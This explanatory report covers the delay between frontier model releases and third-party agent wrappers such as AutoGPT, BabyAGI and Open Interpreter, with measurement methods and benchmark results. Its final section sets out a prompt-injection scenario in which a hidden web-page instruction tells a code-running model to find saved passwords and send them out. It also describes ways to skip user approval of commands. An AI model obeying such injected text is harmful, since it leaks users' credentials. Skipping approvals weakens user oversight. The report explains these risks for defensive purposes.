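# The time lag between frontier model releases and third-party agent wrappers, 2023 to 2026

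## What a wrapper adds to a model and how the lag is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets the model's output back. A model behind an API can describe how to open a file, send an email or press a button, but it cannot do these things itself.

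A model needs a second program to read its output and act on it. This program is called a wrapper, a scaffold or, more recently, a harness. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, programmers with no ties to the AI companies have written wrappers for one major model after another, sometimes within weeks of its release.

The delay matters for safety because a company that tests a model before release cannot test it inside software that nobody has written yet. It is hard to tell whether the delay has shortened since 2023, because "the delay" can mean at least five intervals, and the length of each depends on the dates chosen.

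### How output becomes action

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange between a model and an outside program into five steps. In its example, the program sends the model the question "what is the weather in Paris?" and a list of tools, which here contains only a weather lookup. The model returns a short structured message with the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The program runs its own code to find the temperature, sends a second request containing everything so far plus the result, and receives a sentence for the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own."

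Anthropic makes an exception for a few tools, such as web search and one form of code execution. It runs these on its own servers and returns the finished result to the customer, so the wrapper in these cases is Anthropic's. A wrapper is first-party if it comes from the model's developer and third-party otherwise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is first-party for Claude. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The label depends on the pairing of wrapper and model, so a coding tool from Google that let users pick Claude would be third-party for Claude.

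Most of the history from 2023 to 2026 concerns four additions: a loop, memory, code execution and control of a screen.

A single tool call fetches one fact or performs one action, while an agent loop can make many calls in sequence. In Anthropic's version, the program sends a request and checks why the response stopped. If the reason is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. Any other reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal, ends the loop. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that people now largely reserve "agent" for systems in which the model's output determines which actions happen and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance, the usual word is "workflow".

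A model's parameters do not change while people use it, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless outside software supplies it. The API may not store the history within a conversation either. Anthropic's main interface, for example, is stateless by default, so the caller resends the full history with every request. A wrapper can give the model a practical form of memory by saving notes to a file and pasting them into a later prompt.

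To run code, the wrapper passes the model's commands to a command line (a program that carries out typed instructions) and returns the output to the model. To control a screen, the wrapper sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with, for example, a position to click, and the wrapper moves the mouse there.

Anthropic publishes ready-made formats for several of these tools, including memory, the command line and desktop control, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Claude therefore calls them more reliably than it would call a home-made tool that does the same job. An outside programmer could write such a tool in an afternoon but could not give Claude the same training on it.

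### Affordance and capability

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides terms for this difference between having a tool and being good with it. "Available affordances" are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's surroundings offer it. Its "absolute capabilities" are everything it could do given any set of affordances, and its "contextual capabilities" are what it can do right now with the ones it has. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability but not the contextual one. "Reachable" capabilities, a middle category, are things a system could do after first getting hold of something else. The paper's example is GPT-4, which may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a browser to find an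 online calculator.

On this scheme, a new wrapper leaves the model's absolute capabilities unchanged but widens what it can do in practice. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. Seven models answered the same questions twice, once directly and once with access to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and a way to signal that the task was done. Each model had up to 100 turns in the sandbox. On 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, each repeated 16 times, GPT-5 scored 87.8% without the sandbox and 97.9% with it. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with equal character counts and no word in common. It used the command line to write a script that counted characters, then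 searched through combinations of sentence templates and found 363 that met the requirements.

The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the sandbox, falling from 46.0% to 32.5% on the same mathematics. It had the same command line as GPT-5, but it took nearly twice as many turns per task as the stronger models and did little useful work in them. File operations and computation each made up under 3% of its turns. Cheng and colleagues then trained it inside the sandbox on general reading tasks with no mathematics focus, and its sandbox score rose to 53.3%. The tools had not changed, so this recovery came from the model's improved capability, whereas GPT-5's gain came from giving an unchanged model new tools.

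The experiment did not isolate the effect of a command line, because the sandbox also brought internet access, a loop, and instructions that pushed the models to compute rather than guess. Strong models did not always improve, either. GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% on biomedical questions, and MiniMax-M2, a capable Chinese model, fell from 73.0% to 61.3% on following precise instructions. Sharkey and colleagues note that the program part of a scaffold changes affordances, while the prompts inside it shape capabilities. Most wrappers contain both, which complicates the distinction. Still, the appearance of a wrapper is good evidence that an affordance is available but weak evidence that the model can do much with it, so the lag for each should be measured separately.

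### Five intervals

Each interval is an end date minus a start date. A negative number means that the end event happened first.

An invented example shows how the measures of lag can differ. A company called Northgate announces a model, N-1, on 1 March and gives the first outside programmers access to its API on 11 March. On 21 March, one of them publishes Lathe, a wrapper that runs the model's code on the user's own machine. Northgate launches its own coding agent on 19 June, and an open imitation appears on 24 June. Northgate's next model, N-2, becomes available on 1 September, and Lathe supports it on 3 September. Reliability is judged on a set of 100 programming tasks, with 80 completed tasks as the threshold. Lathe completes 15 in March, and the first wrapper of its kind to complete 80 does so on 16 November.

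| Interval | Start | End | Northgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-wrapper lag | Outsiders' first access to a model | First public third-party wrapper that gives it a certain affordance | 11 March to 21 March: 10 days |
| Outsiders' lead | First third-party version of an affordance | The developer's own version | 21 March to 19 June: 90 days |
| Copy lag | Launch of an agent product | First public imitation | 19 June to 24 June: 5 days |
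| Connection lag | A new model's availability | Support for it in a wrapper that already exists | 1 September to 3 September: 2 days |
| Usefulness lag | First wrapper of a kind | First one to reach a stated level of reliability | 21 March to 16 November: 240 days |

Someone who says that outsiders needed two days and someone who says that they needed eight months could both be right about Northgate.

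Whether the figure is positive or negative matters most for the outsiders' lead. If Northgate had shipped its coding agent with the announcement on 1 March, the lead would have been minus 20 days, and Lathe would have been the follower. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives some reason to expect leads to end even when outsiders start ahead. It describes wrappers as transient because functions that once required scaffolding become native to the model. The developer's "own version" may therefore be an API feature rather than a named product, and the lead should be measured to whichever of the two came first.

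A connection lag can also be negative, if the wrapper's maker had early access and shipped support before the public could use the model. Copy lag ordinarily cannot be negative, because a similar tool that predates the product is not a copy of it. Such a tool is recorded as a positive outsiders' lead instead. The usefulness lag has no natural endpoint, so its length depends on the threshold chosen. For example, if a wrapper first reached 50 of the 100 tasks on 30 June, a threshold of 50 would give a lag of 101 days. For some kinds of wrapper, the usefulness lag may not have ended yet.

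### Which start and which end

The first-wrapper lag for Lathe was 10 days, but only on one choice of dates. Suppose that Northgate opened N-1 to all customers on 10 May, that Lathe's author saved the first version of the code (the "first commit") on 14 March, and that Lathe reached ten thousand users on 20 April. The same wrapper and the same model then yield nine answers, in days:

| Start | First commit, 14 March | Public release, 21 March | Wide use, 20 April |
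|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 1 March | 13 | 20 | 50 |
| Limited access, 11 March | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| General availability, 10 May | −57 | −50 | −20 |

Real releases are spread out in much the same way. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, programmers had to join a waitlist for the API, and the company would begin inviting some of them at once, so limited access coincided with the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* later announced access for every existing customer with a record of successful payments and a plan to admit new developers by the end of July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) dates this opening to 6 July, 114 days after the announcement. A wrapper released in April 2023 therefore came a few weeks after GPT-4 if the lag is measured from the announcement, or a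 few months before it if measured from general availability.

The right starting date can also depend on the affordance. GPT-4 could take images as input, but the programmers OpenAI invited in March could send it only text, and only one partner company was working with the image feature. Nobody else could have built a wrapper that showed GPT-4 a screenshot, so a lag for screen control measured from 14 March would include time when outsiders could not use image input.

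Before announcing GPT-4, OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to test it, and companies such as Duolingo and Stripe were already putting it into their products. OpenAI had picked these testers and companies, and an ordinary programmer had no way to join. It therefore makes more sense to leave them out when measuring the lag, although strictly it could start with their access.

By 2026 companies were releasing some models in more stages. Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak revealed a new class of Anthropic model called Mythos in March, that the company announced it in April with access for selected partners only, and that on 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of that class open to the general public. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) dates the restricted version on Amazon's cloud service to 7 April, 63 days before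 the general release. But Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are separate releases within one class, so a lag measured from the April release to a wrapper for Fable 5 would span two different models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra poses a smaller problem. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that API customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, posted the following week, lists the model as available in the API but doesn't give the day it became available. The resulting uncertainty of several days hardly affects a lag of three months, but it makes a connection lag of a few hours impossible to measure.

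The lag is probably best measured from the day outsiders first get access to the model, when they can start building, to the day the wrapper is publicly released, when others can start using it. The date of the first commit is less reliable because the commit often sits in a private repository and its author can alter the recorded date. Wide use partly reflects publicity. Choosing these dates still leaves open what counts as a wrapper. *What makes a harness a harness* treats the boundary between a harness and an agent framework, a developer kit or an editor plug-in as a research question. The distinction affects the lag because a framework is a set of parts, and months may pass before anyone assembles them into something that runs a task.

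### Hazards

People mostly record the dates of wrappers that became famous, which biases the intervals in different directions. If an unknown student had published a crude version of Lathe on 13 March, N-1's true first-wrapper lag would be 2 days instead of 10, and the outsiders' lead would be 98 days instead of 90. A lag measured to a famous wrapper is therefore an upper limit on the true first-wrapper lag. Averages of the copy lag and the usefulness lag tend to be too short, because they leave out products that nobody copied and kinds of wrapper that never became reliable.

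More frequent model releases can make the lag appear to shrink even if developers work no faster. If major models come out every 60 days, a project that starts on a random day, for reasons unrelated to any of them, will start on average 30 days after the latest release. If models come out every 20 days, the average falls to 10. A short gap therefore means little without some sign that the project needed that particular model, such as code written for it by name or an author's account of having tried its predecessor and failed.

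Many wrappers are not built for a particular model. Cheng and colleagues tested their sandbox on models from six companies and released it as a library that works both with models behind an API and with models that users run themselves. Two of the models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September 2025. The sandbox's first-wrapper lag changes by about seven weeks depending on which of these releases it is measured from, and neither figure means much. The connection lag does apply to such a wrapper and is measured once for each new model.

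A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI told GPT-4's first API users in March 2023 that it would automatically move them to newer versions under the same name, and it promised to support the original version only until 14 June. If a wrapper for GPT-4 worked better in July than in April, its programmers may have improved it, or OpenAI may have changed the model.

Techniques are often older than the models credited with them. The sandbox loop of 2026 builds on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting on the results. Shunyu Yao and colleagues published it in October 2022, five months before GPT-4, so the idea of the loop cannot have been a response to that model. GPT-4 may still have mattered. Qwen3-4B did worse with a command line until it was trained to use one, and an old technique may similarly go unused until a model can use it well. In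 that case, the short gap after the release is real, but it reflects what the new model could do more than how fast anyone wrote the wrapper.

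## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in the weeks after GPT-4

AutoGPT and BabyAGI were the first wrappers for GPT-4 to reach a wide audience. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs the Edinburgh software company Significant Gravitas, launched AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI a few days later. A user gives either program a goal, and the program calls a model repeatedly to pursue it.

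AutoGPT and BabyAGI used existing models rather than newly trained ones. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, describes both programs as running these models in an endless loop, with prompts for reasoning and choosing tools. Most of these components were public before GPT-4.

### What outsiders had before GPT-4

The basic loop came from ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. According to LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, the model writes a "thought" about what to do before each tool call, and the wrapper adds the tool's output to the prompt as an "observation".

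LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase started in October 2022, let programmers assemble a loop of this kind from ready-made parts. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) quotes Chase calling LangChain's agents "NOT a new idea, just a reframing" and crediting ReAct and similar research systems.

Third-party developers had also connected models to web browsers. According to Latent Space, Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 buying AirPods through Chrome in 2021. About a year later Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, released NatBot, which could use Google's search and maps pages to book a restaurant from a single written instruction.

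Because of these precursors, AutoGPT's lag is a poor measure of how long outsiders needed to give GPT-4 a loop and a search tool. LangChain lists easy switching between model providers among its benefits, so a programmer with access to GPT-4 could probably have put it into an existing LangChain agent within days, perhaps within hours, though nobody seems to have recorded how long this took. AutoGPT's lag is a better measure of how long outsiders took to build a program for open-ended goals that might run for hours. LangChain's developers thought this longer horizon set AutoGPT and BabyAGI apart from their own agents, because it called for new planning methods and a different use of memory.

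### AutoGPT's loop

Richards first called the program Entrepreneur-GPT. The commit that introduced its loop, *Adds beginings of autonomous loop using gtp-4 api*, consists of a single 150-line file, just under half of which is a prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of an AI that runs businesses to increase its own net worth, with a second goal of growing a Twitter account. It lists 12 commands, including searching Google, registering an account on a website and starting more copies of GPT-4. The model has to answer in a fixed format, with one command and "thoughts" that include reasoning, a plan and "constructive self-criticism".

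None of the commands worked. The program printed GPT-4's reply and then waited for a person to type something, and it had no code for searching or for registering anything. It also mishandled the conversation history. To decide how many earlier messages to resend, it subtracted the prompt's length in characters from a limit of 2,000. The prompt was longer than that, so the result was negative, and the program would have sent GPT-4 no earlier messages until the conversation reached several hundred. Richards soon raised the limit and added a function for each command, but at first these functions were placeholders. The search function, for example, only returned a line announcing a Google search.

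By the second half of April the program did act. Its loop worked roughly like this:

```
history = []
repeat:
    reply = model(role, goals, commands, memories, history)
    show reply.thoughts, reply.criticism, reply.command
    if continuous mode is off:
        wait for the user to approve, comment or quit
    result = run(reply.command)
    add reply and result to history
```

Suppose that a user asks for a comparison of three waterproof hiking boots under £120, saved to a file. An untroubled run, invented here for illustration, might go as follows:

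| Turn | Thought | Criticism | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need current models and prices | My own knowledge may be out of date | Search for waterproof boots under £120 | Ten links |
| 2 | The first link looks like a review | One review may be biased | Read the first link | Five boots, two of them with prices |
| 3 | I need a third price | I should avoid long pages | Search for the third boot's price | £110 |
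| 4 | I can now compare them | I should check that nothing is missing | Write the comparison to a file | File saved |
| 5 | The goal is complete | None | Finish | The loop ends |

The wrapper acts only on the command. The thought and criticism that the model also writes can help only if they influence what it writes next. Unlike ReAct, which puts the thought first, Richards's first format put the command before the thoughts. Because a model writes its output in order, GPT-4 had already chosen a command by the time it wrote the criticism, which could at best improve the next turn.

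Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the program's instruction page, describes two ways of running it. By default, the program stopped before each command for the user's approval, although the project advertised a fully autonomous GPT-4. The user could enter "y" to approve the command, "y -5" to approve the next five, or "n" to quit, and could also type feedback, such as telling the program to use a different review site. In continuous mode, the program ran commands without approval. Significant Gravitas advised against this mode and warned that the program might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised. Latent Space also judged continuous runs "very likely to go wrong" and in need of close watching.

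### BabyAGI's loop

BabyAGI was much smaller. Nakajima's first public script had 105 lines of working code, while AutoGPT had grown to about 7,300 lines by the time Latent Space compared them in April. Instead of asking the model for its next action, BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and makes three separate calls to the model in each round:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task = take the first item from tasks
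    context = look up related earlier results
    result = model("do this task", objective, context, task)
    store result
    new = model("suggest new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks = model("put these in order", objective, tasks + new)
```

The first call executes a task, the second creates tasks and the third sets priorities. A database stores the earlier results and retrieves them by similarity of meaning.

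With the same boots as the objective and "list what a buyer should compare" as the first task, the execution call returns weight, waterproofing and price. The task-creation call uses this result to generate three more tasks: name some suitable boots, find their prices and find their weights. The prioritisation call puts the naming task first because the other two depend on it. In the second round, the execution call names three boots, the task-creation call adds "check how long each boot lasts", and the prioritisation call might put that last. In the third round, the program moves on to the prices.

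The original BabyAGI would have gone wrong at this point because it could not look up a price. It could only have produced one from the model's training data, whether or not it was correct. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima's first version did not carry out its own answers, and that other developers, including a team from LangChain, then made versions that could act on the internet. The first version gave a model a loop and a memory but no tools. It barely qualifies as a "wrapper" in the strict sense, since all it did with the model's output was put it into more prompts.

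The script also had no test for whether it had met the objective. Each round removed one task, so if the task-creation call added two, the list grew by one. After ten rounds the boots project would have 11 tasks left, and the program would keep running until somebody stopped it.

LangChain's developers still saw an advantage in the design. They had noticed that agents that choose one step at a time, as AutoGPT and ReAct do, sometimes lost track of the original objective after a few steps. They guessed that a written task list would help the model stay on the objective, but they described this as an anecdotal impression and did not test it.

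### Dating the releases

Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates the "first version" of AutoGPT to 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, partly supports this. It lists the repository as created at 09:21 UTC on 16 March, with "entrepreneur-gpt" among the repository's earlier names. But the code may not have been public then, and the loop was added after the first commit, so the loop probably dates from 16 March at the earliest. Kahn and Latent Space both date the public release to 30 March, when Richards posted a demo and invited people to try the program.

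On 2 April Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, shared one of Richards's posts and called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering. A day later, according to Know Your Meme, AutoGPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects. By 12 April more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred it.

Counted in days, the lag comes out as follows:

| Start | Repository created, 16 March | Public launch, 30 March | Top of GitHub's trending list, 3 April |
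|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's announcement and first API access, 14 March | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| General API availability, 6 July | −112 | −98 | −94 |

The best figure for the lag is 16 days. The 2-day figure suggests how fast outsiders reacted, but after two days there was at most a chat program with a business plan in its prompt, which gave GPT-4 no affordances. The 20-day figure depends on when Karpathy happened to post.

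The negative figures matter in practice because a programmer still waiting for GPT-4 API access in June could download a wrapper for the model but could not use GPT-4 with it. When OpenAI widened access in July, it said millions of developers had requested it since March. Richards's code calls GPT-4 through the API, so he must have been given access early, though the date is not recorded.

Nakajima described his "task-driven autonomous agent" on 28 March, 14 days after GPT-4's release, and then published a shortened version of the code as BabyAGI. Ecosyste.ms gives the repository's creation time as 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Seattle, Nakajima's local time. The lag from GPT-4 to public code is therefore 19 days in Seattle time and 20 in UTC. Nakajima's description came out two days before AutoGPT's launch, and his code three days after it.

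### How well they worked

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early measurement, using 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. The questions are more tedious than difficult. One requires finding how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A harder one starts from a photograph of two astronauts on a NASA page and requires finding which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. Each question has one short correct answer that a program can check, and the question writers made sure the answer did not appear online in plain text. Answering usually takes some mix of web browsing, reading files, running code and interpreting images.

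The questions come in three levels. Level 1 generally needs no more than one tool and five steps, Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps with several tools, and Level 3 can take any number of steps. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4 alone and to AutoGPT running on GPT-4. They also tested GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins, which are add-ons for browsing or running code, and chose the plugins by hand for each question.

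| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

AutoGPT took slightly longer than a person on Level 1 and got about one answer in seven right. On Level 2 it answered only one of 245 questions correctly, while GPT-4 without tools answered about six. Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT disappointing even on Level 1 compared with plain GPT-4, but in their own results AutoGPT is ahead there by about eight questions out of 146. The lead may not mean much, since they give a margin of 2.5 points for GPT-4's Level 1 score and none for AutoGPT's.

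*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that AutoGPT averaged 5% and GPT-4 averaged 4% on the 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team kept private, a difference of three questions. AutoGPT's commands and loop made GPT-4 slower but hardly more successful.

AutoGPT's low scores in "GAIA: a benchmark for General AI Assistants" are unlikely to be the result of a bad setup by the testers, since one of them, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4 were partly to blame, and they wanted a new test. The paper appeared in November 2023, eight months after AutoGPT's launch, so the scores don't describe the version people downloaded in April, which was probably worse.

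Errors that build up over a long task would account for much of the drop between levels. If Level 2 questions take twice as many steps as Level 1 questions and each step is equally likely to fail, AutoGPT's success rate on Level 2 should be the square of its rate on Level 1, which is about 2%, or five questions. AutoGPT answered only one correctly, so something else may also have gone wrong on long tasks, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

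Users' reports suggest that AutoGPT struggled to finish large projects and stay on course. On its discussion board, one user described asking it to develop an automated trading system. It gathered information, wrote an algorithm and tested it on past data, but always crashed before the end. The user's other large projects either hit a bug or got "stuck in a loop". Another user, after four days of testing, found it hard to keep the program from veering off course.

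A likely cause of the loops is the limit on how much text a model can process at once. Once a run exceeds that limit, the wrapper has to omit some earlier steps. In the boots example, suppose the record of the first search has dropped out of the prompt by turn 30. The prompt still contains the goal and the list of commands, but nothing shows that a search has been done, so the model would probably search for waterproof boots again. To prevent this, AutoGPT retrieved relevant earlier steps from storage, but that works only if the lookup returns the right ones.

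A program stuck in a loop also costs money. In 2023 GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A turn that sent 6,000 tokens and got back 500 cost 21 cents, so 50 such turns cost $10.50, whether or not they achieved anything. BabyAGI made three calls for every task. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs, though he could also easily imagine situations in which they would be hard to control. Significant Gravitas also warned users about the expense, and asked anyone who got good results in a complex business setting to share them.

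BabyAGI has no comparable score. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that general-purpose agents of the time were of limited use beyond making lists. Some users got BabyAGI to test and simplify code, with a lot of guidance.

The usefulness lag for this kind of wrapper was therefore much longer than 16 days. The wrappers caused part of the delay. *MMAC-Copilot* lists another GPT-4 agent, FRIDAY, at 24% on GAIA's private questions by April 2024, nearly five times AutoGPT's score, although OpenAI may have improved GPT-4 in the meantime. Scores above 50% required newer models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions for a general-purpose agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If an agent counts as useful once it answers half the questions correctly, the lag was at most about 30 months, from AutoGPT's launch to that report in October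 2025. It may have been much shorter, since other agents could have reached 50% earlier.

### Did they need GPT-4?

The case for a link to GPT-4 is strongest for AutoGPT. The code for its first loop specifies GPT-4, and Richards advertised the project as an attempt to make that model autonomous. The original prompt provides weaker evidence. It limits memory to 6,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens, which is as much text as the standard version of GPT-4 could take in and about twice what GPT-3.5 Turbo could handle at the time. Richards seems to have designed the program around the new model.

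Significant Gravitas offered a GPT-3.5-only mode of AutoGPT for people who had no access to GPT-4. With millions on the GPT-4 waitlist, a large share of AutoGPT's users in April 2023 must have used that mode or starred the project without running it. The excitement about AutoGPT is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had crossed some threshold of ability.

BabyAGI's link to GPT-4 is weaker still. E2B's *A simple framework for managing tasks using AI*, an entry in a catalogue of agents, says that BabyAGI could use GPT-4 but gives its default model as "GPT3-turbo", presumably GPT-3.5 Turbo. The idea came from HustleGPT, a fad for using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", rather than from anything that only GPT-4 could do. Nakajima told Kahn that he had noticed people doing this and wondered whether he could automate the whole process.

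A direct test would run the same wrapper with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. Mialon and colleagues ran AutoGPT only with GPT-4, and GAIA might not have revealed a difference even if they had tested both. Without a wrapper, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 8 of the 300 private questions and GPT-4 answered 12, and differences are hard to detect when scores are that close to zero.

GPT-4's release may have mattered less for the model itself than for drawing programmers' attention to what models could do. Two of them then combined parts that had been available for months. The 16-day lag is still a fair measure for AutoGPT, because Richards wrote it explicitly for GPT-4. The 19-day lag for BabyAGI is harder to defend, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to API customers at the start of March. If that was the model BabyAGI needed, its lag was about a month.

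## Running code on the user's own machine

A week before Richards launched AutoGPT, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to write and run code. Open Interpreter, a third-party program that runs a model's code on the user's own computer, came out months later and openly imitated OpenAI's product, though people often say it came first. Its author was ahead of OpenAI only in letting a model run code without the restrictions that OpenAI had imposed.

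### OpenAI's hosted version

OpenAI's post *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023) introduced add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. Companies such as Expedia and Wolfram made the first ones, and OpenAI hosted two itself, a web browser and Code Interpreter. Code Interpreter let the model run Python in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers. A user could upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart and download the result. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later code could use earlier results.

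At first OpenAI admitted only a few people from a waitlist, but some outsiders were soon using the tool heavily. On his blog, *Weeknotes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) listed notes dated 1 May on getting extra Python packages and two other programming tools to run inside it. By June he was using it every day. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began a week-long rollout on 6 July to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan. By the end of August it had renamed the feature Advanced Data Analysis, so the feature can be hard to trace in accounts from that autumn.

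RepositoryStats' *OpenInterpreter / open-interpreter* gives 14 July as the day Open Interpreter's repository was created. Killian (2023), in *Show HN*, a post to the programmers' forum Hacker News, announced the program on 30 August as a summer's work. It drew wide notice in September: Trendshift's *openinterpreter/openinterpreter* has it first appearing on GitHub's trending list on the 8th. Every one of these dates falls after both of OpenAI's, as the gaps in days show:

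| OpenAI's date | Repository created, 14 July | Announcement, 30 August | First on GitHub's trending list, 8 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access for outsiders, 23 March | 113 | 160 | 169 |
| Rollout to all paying users, 6 July | 8 | 55 | 64 |

The code was probably public for some time before 30 August. The release notes collected in Safety CLI's *Open-interpreter* list a Windows fix by another programmer several versions before the one that added Code Llama, and the August announcement already mentions Code Llama. They describe the earliest listed version as "a minimal, open-source implementation of OpenAI's Code Interpreter". Open Interpreter's README (the instruction page) compares it with OpenAI's product and ends by quoting OpenAI's launch post.

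Open Interpreter may not have been the first imitation either. Dominic Bäumer's unofficial Code Interpreter API is a library that lets programmers build the same feature into their own software. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 10 July and its first downloadable package to 14 July. Measured to the package's release, the copy lag for Code Interpreter is therefore at most 113 days from the March launch, or 8 days from the July rollout.

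The 8-day lag suggests a quick reaction to the rollout, as do the names of both projects. But the GPT-4 API opened to existing paying customers the same day, so programmers who had wanted to build something like this since March might have been waiting for access to the model. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI offered code execution before any outsider did. Its launch post said that many developers were already experimenting with ideas similar to plugins. A script that passes a model's output to Python needs only a few lines, so somebody may well have published one before 23 March. Bäumer's package came 113 days after the March launch, but an earlier script would put outsiders ahead of OpenAI. It is certain only that the two best-known imitations came later.

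### How the local version works

Open Interpreter relies on function calling, the structured tool request described earlier, and gives the model a single function named exec(). The function takes the name of a programming language and a piece of code. The loop runs roughly as follows:

```
messages = [instructions, the user's request]
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    show reply
    if reply contains no code: stop and wait for the user
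    if auto-run is off: ask the user to approve the code
    output = run the code on this computer
    show output
    add reply and output to messages
```

Willison (2024) gives an example in *open-interpreter* using OpenAI's GPT-4o. He typed "find largest files on my desktop". The model wrote Python code, and the program showed him the code and prompted him to approve running it. After he agreed, the code ran on his computer and its output went back to the model, which listed five files, the largest a 4.06-gigabyte screen recording.

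OpenAI's hosted version could not have done this task because it had no access to his desktop. He could not have uploaded the files for inspection either, because all five exceeded its 100-megabyte limit, and the largest was about 40 times the limit.

Returning the output to the model also lets it correct mistakes. If the first script had looked for the desktop in the wrong folder, Python would have returned an error message, and the model could have tried another folder in the next round.

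A general function for running code makes most of AutoGPT's separate commands unnecessary, since a program can search, read pages and write files. It also makes it harder for users to judge what they are approving. Open Interpreter's users have to review a page of Python rather than a short request like AutoGPT's "search for waterproof boots". This is hardest for users who can't read Python, who also gain the most from having a model write it.

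Users can also turn approval off with the "-y" option or the auto_run setting. The README advises anyone who does so to watch the program "like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the window. It also shows how to instruct the model to add "-y" to its shell commands, which skips the commands' own confirmation prompts.

### What the restrictions protected

Open Interpreter's README lists the hosted version's limits as reasons to prefer the local one. Most of them also gave some protection:

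| | Hosted Code Interpreter, 2023 | Open Interpreter | Protection from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Uploads of up to 100 MB | Any file the user can open | Code could damage only copies |
| Running time | 120 seconds | No limit | Endless loops stopped by themselves |
| Internet | None | Full access | Code could not send data out, attack other computers or download anything harmful |
| Packages | A limited, pre-installed set | Any package | Less chance of running malicious or faulty software |
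| State | Cleared when the session ended | Kept on the user's disk | Damage and leftover programs did not last |

OpenAI said it used a sandbox to keep AI-generated code from having unintended side effects in the real world. It blocked internet access for the same reason, conceding that this made the tool less useful but calling it the right trade-off to start with. It also listed limits on each session's resources among its safety measures, without explaining them. The time limit probably protected OpenAI's computers more than anyone's data, and the 100-megabyte cap did little for safety. Users' files were protected because the code could reach only those they uploaded.

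If Willison had asked for more free disk space, the model might have written a script that deleted every file on his desktop larger than one gigabyte. The script would have deleted three of his five files, and Python's ordinary delete command doesn't move files to the recycle bin. In the hosted version, the same script could have deleted only copies of files he had uploaded.

The internet block guarded against deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Before OpenAI launched plugins, testers who attacked them for the company found that plugins without safeguards could be used for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. If a model running code on the user's computer opens a web page while researching boots, and the page contains a hidden instruction to find the user's saved passwords and send them to a certain address, the code may be able to do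 both. The 2023 sandbox prevented this because it did not contain the passwords and could not send data out.

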